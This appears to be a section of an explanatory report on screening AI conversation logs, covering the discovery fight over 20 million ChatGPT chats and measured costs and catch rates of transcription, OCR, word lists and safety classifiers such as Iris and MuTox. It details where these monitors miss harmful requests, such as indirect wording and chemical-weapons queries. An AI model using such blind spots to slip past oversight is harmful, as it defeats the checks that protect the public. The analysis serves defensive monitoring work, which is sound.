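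In July 2025, the news organisations and their expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations contained relevant output, or 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million. Even 200 would be enough to estimate the rate to within about 14%, if the sample were random and someone could find them all.

OpenAI offered to find the relevant conversations with search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of text that a conversation shares with the articles, and to hand over only the matches. In a December filing, OpenAI (2025) proposed that the two sides study the remaining conversations through metadata and classifier outputs, so that nobody outside the company would read them. The news organisations insisted on the full sample.

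OpenAI's main argument was privacy. Its software removes names and contact details, but not private information that doesn't identify anyone, such as medical details or confidential source code. OpenAI also cited a 2021 case involving the weight-loss company Noom, in which a judge ordered that search terms be used on an automated coach's logs, rather than that every user's chats be released. It added that The New York Times had objected to handing over 82,150 of its own chat logs.

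News Plaintiffs (2025) replied in a letter to the court that the removal of personal details, together with a court order limiting access to the logs, already protected users. They called the privacy argument a pretext for withholding evidence that ChatGPT substitutes for their journalism. According to OpenAI, they also objected that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' confidential work.

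The two sides also disagreed about what counted as relevant. OpenAI said the news organisations had conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant. The news organisations denied conceding this and cited OpenAI's own research, in which 14% to 24% of ChatGPT use was for finding information on topics such as current events, products and recipes. That share of the sample would be 2.8 to 4.8 million conversations. OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter of November 14 that a question about how to poach an egg has no bearing on the news organisations' claims.

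The higher estimate is at least 2,000 times the lower one, and search terms would work well only for the kind of conversation counted in the lower one. If ChatGPT reproduces a passage from an article, n-gram matching should find it. If a user asks about the day's events and then doesn't visit a newspaper's site, the conversation may contain neither the newspaper's name nor any of its sentences. Safety teams have to make a similar choice about what to count. A word list may cover most requests that name a particular poison, but a much smaller share of all conversations in which someone is planning to hurt another person.

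### The ruling and the problem of checking a search

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over all 20 million conversations with personal details removed. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on January 5, 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes Stein's finding that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Under that standard, Stein did not have to decide how many relevant conversations a search would have missed.

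According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Stein accepted that conversations unconnected with the news organisations' articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's argument that its use of the articles was fair. Stein also found that no legal authority required Wang to choose the least burdensome method. Wang had concluded that reducing the number of conversations to 20 million, removing personal details and restricting access protected users sufficiently.

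The article also raises a practical objection to OpenAI's offer. If one side controls the software, the index and the matching rules, the other side can't check whether the results are complete or try a different search. Suppose the sample contained 1,200 relevant conversations and OpenAI's search found half of them. The other 600 would be about one in 33,000 of the unflagged conversations, so a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 at random to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With the full sample, the news organisations could search for their own terms and read only the matches that OpenAI's search had missed.

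## Measured comparisons with full transcription and with classifiers

People usually spot keywords in speech, instead of transcribing everything, to save money, but at 2026 prices most of that saving is gone. One of the most accurate commercial services transcribes a million hours of speech for about $100,000. A fast free model makes more mistakes but needs only about $900 of rented computing, and an index for keyword spotting would cost roughly the same. Typed logs need no transcription, so the alternative to a word list is a classifier. A classifier released in November 2026 caught 79% of harmful requests in its developer's own test, but it also flagged 5% of harmless ones.

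### What transcription costs

Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists the error rate, speed and price of dozens of services. Prices are per 1,000 minutes, so a listed price of $1 equals $60,000 for a million hours of audio. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the speed of free models on an Nvidia A100, a graphics processor common in data centres. The table uses a rental price of $3 an hour for an A100.

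| System | Words wrong | Speed (times real time) | Cost of a million hours | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepAudio 2.5 ASR | 4.7% | 136 | $22,000 | Artificial Analysis |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | 2.0% | 342 | $100,000 | Artificial Analysis |
| Scribe v3 | 1.9% | 56 | $200,000 | Artificial Analysis |
| Google Chirp 3 | 4.3% | 31 | $960,000 | Artificial Analysis |
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.4% | 525 | $5,700 | Srivastav and colleagues |
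| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 6.1% | 3,390 | $900 | Srivastav and colleagues |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 7.4% | 2,730 | $1,100 | Srivastav and colleagues |
| FastConformer CTC Large | 9.0% | 6,400 | $470 | Srivastav and colleagues |

The two groups of error rates come from different recordings, so only figures from the same tester are comparable. The price of MAI-Transcribe-2 may rise soon. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) describes the current price as an offer that lasts until the end of the year. The previous version costs more than three times as much.

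The costs for free models are minimums because they cover processing short clips in large batches, but not fetching the audio or storing the results. On longer recordings, a multilingual version of Parakeet TDT slowed from 3,330 to 1,000 times real time, which would bring its cost to about $3,000.

Nobody appears to publish a price for a spotting index, but the two CTC models in the table provide a good estimate. A CTC (connectionist temporal classification) model estimates the probability of every letter or word fragment for each short slice of sound. Software can then produce a transcript by picking the likeliest sequence, or spot keywords by calculating how well a listed term fits. Both tasks share most of the computing, so an index would cost about as much as a transcript from the same model, or $470 to $1,100. Transcription with Parakeet TDT also costs an amount in that range, and it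 makes fewer mistakes than either CTC model. Spotting might save around $2,000 per million hours on long recordings, where the CTC models keep their speed.

Transcripts also take up less space. At 150 words a minute, a million hours of speech comes to about 54 gigabytes of text. An index as compact as BBN's from 2006 would fill a terabyte, and the neural vectors that Yusuf and colleagues store would fill 144 terabytes.

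Spotting could still find words that the transcript gets wrong. A search of transcripts with a 2% error rate can miss more than 2% of listed terms, because most of the words in that average are common ones that are easy to recognise. In the tests by Barreiros and colleagues, Whisper transcribed only 40% to 71% of the listed terms correctly. MAI-Transcribe-2 has a keyword biasing feature, which lets a customer supply unusual words in advance so that the model is more likely to recognise them. This gives transcription some of the benefit of spotting, but only for terms that the customer already knows. To use it for new slang, a company would have to transcribe the audio again, and by then it may have deleted the recordings.

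### What reading screenshots costs

Extracting text from a hundred million screenshots would cost from under $20,000 to $400,000. The highest figure comes from Mistral AI's *Pricing*, which lists $4 per 1,000 pages for its current text reader. Eden AI's *Mistral OCR 4 vs Top Document Parsing APIs* lists $2 for pages submitted in bulk. Ingle's *7 Best Open-Source OCR Models 2025* reports that Google, Amazon and Microsoft charged $1.50 per 1,000 pages for basic text extraction, falling to $0.60 beyond the first million pages. Ai2's *olmocr*, a free program from a nonprofit research institute, converts a million pages for less than $200.

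| Reader | Price per 1,000 pages | Cost of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI, standard | $4.00 | $400,000 |
| Mistral AI, in bulk | $2.00 | $200,000 |
| Google, Amazon or Microsoft | $1.50, then $0.60 | $61,000 |
| Ai2's olmocr | under $0.20 | under $20,000 |

These prices are for document pages, and a screenshot of a crowded desktop may take more processing than a printed page. But an agent often takes several screenshots of nearly the same screen, so skipping the near-duplicates could lower the cost considerably.

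An index built without reading the pages is cheaper. IBM's page-image model would need 33 days of processing, which would cost about $2,400 at $3 an hour, but it could easily miss a single word. An index of likely readings, like the ones researchers built for manuscripts, would cost nearly as much as reading the pages.

A company pays for transcription or reading only once. It can then search the stored text for any new term at almost no cost, and it already has the text of many conversations.

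### Scoring every typed message

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes Iris, a classifier that the AI company Reflection built to review logged conversations. Most of the comparison models read a written policy and then generate a verdict, some after a long passage of reasoning. Iris processes the conversation once, without reading a policy or generating text, and returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm, such as fraud, grooming or biological weapons. Software flags the message if the highest score passes a threshold.

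Reflection made Iris by cutting down one of its own language models. The researchers tested how well a simple formula could predict harm from the numbers inside each of the model's 32 layers. The 18th layer gave better predictions than the last one, so they removed everything after it and added two scoring units, one for users' requests and one for the assistant's responses. The model is a "mixture of experts", meaning it contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. The researchers kept only the most frequently used half of these sub-networks. Iris still has 28.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, but it uses only 3.2 billion for any one token, which reduces the computation needed.

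The test set has 3,195 requests and 4,338 responses, including both harmful and harmless grey-area cases. For each model, the researchers chose the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of the harmless items. The table shows the share of harmful items that each model flagged at that threshold.

| Model | Computing per item, relative to Iris | Harmful requests caught | Harmful responses caught |
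|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 1.0 | 78.6% | 93.2% |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 2.0 | 40.4% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 2.8 | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 3.0 | 66.1% | 35.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 3.2 | 62.3% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.3 | 46.6% | 31.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 10.0 | 51.2% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2 | 66.1% | 39.5% |

The last three are general-purpose models, and they recognise harm better than the table suggests. When the limit was 10% instead of 5%, DeepSeek caught 87.3% of harmful requests, nearly as many as Iris at 88.6%. The reasoning models' scores tend to be close to 0 or 1, so a slightly stricter threshold can discard many harmful items. More reasoning didn't always help. With less reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B caught 70.6% of harmful requests and 57.2% of harmful responses.

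Iris had some advantages in this comparison. Reflection wrote both the test and the policy behind it, and trained Iris on that policy, whereas most other models saw the policy only in their instructions. Iris had an average F1 score of 94.1 on four public sets of requests, from which the researchers had removed items that conflicted with the policy. DeepSeek scored 94.0 and GLM 94.2, although both used far more computing.

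The researchers did not test a word list, so the results don't show how many of the same requests a string search would have found. Iris is also intended for English conversations, and they have not yet evaluated it on agent transcripts with tool calls.

A 5% limit on false alarms still allows a great many in a large archive. In an archive of 100 million requests with 10,000 harmful ones, Iris would catch 7,860 of the harmful requests and flag about 5 million harmless ones. Only one flagged request in 637 would be harmful, compared with one in 197 for the word list in the worked example on screening. The true number of false alarms could be lower, because ordinary traffic contains fewer grey-area requests than the test did. Ovalle and colleagues advise operators to set the threshold using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

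A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more harm. The paper doesn't report how many harmful requests Iris catches at a 1% false positive rate, but it reports an average of 72.8% caught across false positive rates from 0 to 10%. Between 5% and 10%, Iris catches 78.6% to 88.6%, so below 5% it must catch an average of 57% to 67%. At 1%, it might therefore catch only 50% to 60% of the harmful requests in this test. That is close to the 51% assumed for the word list at the same false positive rate, but the 51% is invented and the test is harder than ordinary traffic, so the two may differ widely in practice.

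Iris found harmful responses easier to detect than harmful requests. One likely reason is that a user can ask indirectly, but a response has to spell out the details to be useful. Searching responses with a word list would probably also find more harmful content, but it would match refusals and safety warnings too.

### Classifiers that judge speech without a transcript

Researchers at Meta developed MuTox, which uses one network to turn a clip of speech into a vector and a much smaller network to score the vector for toxicity. The paper *MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) compares this classifier with searching Whisper transcripts for words on a list. It also tests the classifier on the transcripts instead of the sound. The table shows the share of toxic clips that each method found.

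| Language | Word list on transcripts | MuTox on sound | MuTox on transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31% | 23% | 67% |
| Spanish | 33% | 32% | 74% |
| Average of 30 languages | 35% | 48% | 58% |

In English and Spanish, the researchers set MuTox's threshold to match the word list's precision of about 40%. At that precision, searching transcripts with the word list found more toxic English clips than running MuTox on the audio alone. The paper also reports that the version of MuTox that uses transcripts has an average F1 score of 0.38, double the word list's 0.19. *Seamless* (2023), an earlier report on the classifier, similarly gives MuTox almost 30% better recall than the word list, and higher recall still when it works from transcripts.

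The averages over 30 languages are harder to interpret. MuTox had the stricter test, because the researchers required it to reach at least 30% precision in most languages, while the word list averaged 17%. They also chose many of the clips because the word list had flagged their transcripts, which makes the list's recall look better than it would on random speech. Even so, the list found no toxic clips in Urdu or Mandarin, where MuTox found 88% and 35% of them from the audio.

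The word list did best on profanity, with recall above 80%, and did poorly on hate speech and threats. In English, variants of two common swear words accounted for about half of what it found. "Stupid" and "fool" produced many hits, but human annotators considered few of them toxic. An operator could improve a list like this one just by removing the words that produce mostly false positives.

The gaming platform Roblox uses a speech classifier on a much larger scale. Its internal system handles up to 10,000 requests per second, according to Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026). Roblox also publishes an open-source model. At a false positive rate of 1%, Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) reports English recall of 30.9% for the first version and 59.1% for the second. The third version, released in June 2026,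 reaches 67.9%. Its recall in other languages ranges from about 30% in Czech and Arabic to 75% in Polish.

The English precision of 68.5% would be much lower in most archives of AI conversations. Together with the recall and false positive rate, it implies that about 3% of the test clips were abusive. If only one clip in 10,000 were abusive, then at the same recall and false positive rate, about one in 150 flagged clips would be abusive. Roblox gives no comparison with a word list applied to transcripts.

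In an earlier Roblox paper, *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment*, Liu, Nandwana and colleagues (2024) measured how well such a classifier finds different kinds of abuse in English voice chat. Their basic model's average precision was 94 for profanity, 66 for racism, 37 for bullying and 35 for dating and sexting. The researchers note that profanity and racism depend more on particular words. Profanity was also far more common in the test audio, which raises its score. But racism and sexting each made up about 11% of the audio by length, so the difference between their scores is better evidence that the classifier is strongest where a word list would also do well. The training labels came from automatic transcripts, so the classifier may have learned some of the transcripts' mistakes.

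Developers skip the transcript mainly to save time and computing. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) takes its harm score from the part of Whisper that processes sound and reaches a decision 60% to 70% faster than systems that transcribe first. This speed matters more for stopping a live conversation than for searching an archive, where the cheapest transcripts cost less than a tenth of a cent per hour. *AudioGuard* (2026) still transcribes speech and uses a separate classifier for other sounds. Its developers trained the text classifier on written examples converted to speech and back to text, to prepare it for transcription errors.

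### A word list in front of a classifier

The largest published test of a word list followed by a classifier comes from the filtering of training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a language model that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They had about 410 million web documents to check for the first stage of training.

To make the list, they had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on dangerous biology, then asked it to confirm that each term was relevant. They also dropped terms that appeared mostly in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. Any document with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier. About 35 million documents, or 8.42% of the total, met that threshold.

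Building and running the whole filter took 0.83% as much computing as training the model. About a quarter of that was used to run the classifier on the 35 million web documents. Without the word list, running the classifier on all 410 million would have taken about 2.6% of the training computing instead of 0.2%. The real saving was probably somewhat smaller, because documents that contain two listed terms are likely to be longer than average.

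In tests, the list caught 98% of the documents on dangerous biology, with a precision of 44% to 58%. That recall figure is hard to apply to other archives. Most of the harmful test documents were scientific papers, or rewritten versions of them, from the same collection as the papers that supplied the list's terms. The rest came from the web, but the researchers had labelled only web documents that the list had already flagged, so the test couldn't detect harmful web pages that the list had missed. Scientific papers are also much longer than most chatbot requests.

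The trained models provide another check on what the filter missed. On a multiple-choice test of the unwanted knowledge, a model trained on unfiltered data scored 53%. A model trained without the documents the list flagged scored 40%, and guessing would give 25%. After the researchers removed questions that models could answer without seeing the question, the scores fell to 43% and 35%. Some of the remaining knowledge may have come from documents the list missed, but the model could also have worked out some answers from general biology.

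O'Brien and colleagues could tolerate many false alarms because each one only removed a document from their training data. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities even when they skipped the classifier and discarded everything the list had flagged. In a deployment log, someone has to read each message flagged by mistake. The list includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", so it would flag many conversations with biology students.

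Some developers also use both hand-written rules and trained classifiers to check a chatbot's answers. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Polish language models with an output filter of this kind.

### The cost of scoring everything

Iris uses about 9.8 trillion calculations per item in Reflection's test, so scoring 100 million requests would take about 10^21 calculations. At the speed O'Brien and colleagues achieved in training, a single Nvidia H100 processor would need about 490 hours, which would cost $1,500 at $3 an hour. But estimates like this can be far too low. The same method gives about 38 processor-hours for the *Deep Ignorance* filter, but the actual run used 80 processors for a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours, perhaps because string search and data loading took much of the time. If the estimate for Iris were too low by the same factor,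 scoring the requests would cost about $110,000.

Reading the flagged requests may cost just as much. Mistral AI charges $1.40 per million tokens of input and $4.40 per million tokens of output for GLM 5.2, a fairly capable model. At those prices, judging one request of ordinary length costs a little under one cent. The table assumes a price of one cent per request, an archive of 100 million requests with 10,000 harmful ones, and the published catch rate for Iris at its 5% limit. For the word list, it uses the rates from the worked example, and it assumes the two methods' errors are independent.

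| First search | Harmful requests sent to the reader | All requests sent | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 5,100 | 1.0 million | $10,000 |
| Word list, then Iris on the hits | 4,000 | 54,000 | $540 |
| Iris on everything | 7,860 | 5.0 million | $50,000 |
| Anything flagged by either | 8,950 | 6.0 million | $60,000 |

Filtering the archive with the word list before running Iris is extremely cheap, but the list misses 60% of the harmful requests, so Iris never reads them. Running Iris on the whole archive would find about 3,850 more, at $13 to $41 for each extra one, depending on how efficiently Iris runs. That is a low price for finding planned violence or a weapons attempt, but a company that only wants examples of a common scam might prefer the 4,000 that the filtered search finds for $540.

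In practice the two methods' errors would not be independent, because both methods do best on requests with obvious wording. Running Iris on the word list's hits would therefore lose fewer harmful requests than the table shows, and adding a word list to Iris would add fewer finds than the 1,090 in the last row. Harmless requests with alarming words would probably also trigger both methods more often, which means more reading.

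### Where a word list still helps

Speed is a word list's clearest advantage. A safety team that learns of a new code word can search for it the same day, whereas a classifier like Iris may need new labelled examples and more training. A hundred million messages of 6 kilobytes each come to 600 gigabytes. One processor core searching 200 megabytes a second would finish in 50 minutes, if the text isn't in compressed storage as OpenAI's older chats are. The team could then use the hits as the first examples for training the classifier. Models that follow a written policy can also take a new instruction without retraining, but one of them, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, needs about three times as much computing as Iris and missed more harmful content in Reflection's test.

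Keyword spotting also works well for agent logs because they contain exact paths and addresses. Reflection has tested Iris only on conversations of up to 128,000 tokens and not on tool calls, and the METR investigation found that reading long transcripts with a more capable model is expensive.

An operator can also use a word list to check a classifier that already scores everything. Iris missed 61 of the 157 chemical-weapons requests in its test, its worst result in any category. Chemical names are specific enough that a list might find some of these, although both methods would miss indirect requests. The operator could search only the messages that Iris scored as harmless and read a sample of the hits. If almost none were harmful, the list would add little for those terms. The same search would also reveal messages that the classifier never scored, such as the contractor chats that Anthropic's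 filters did not cover.
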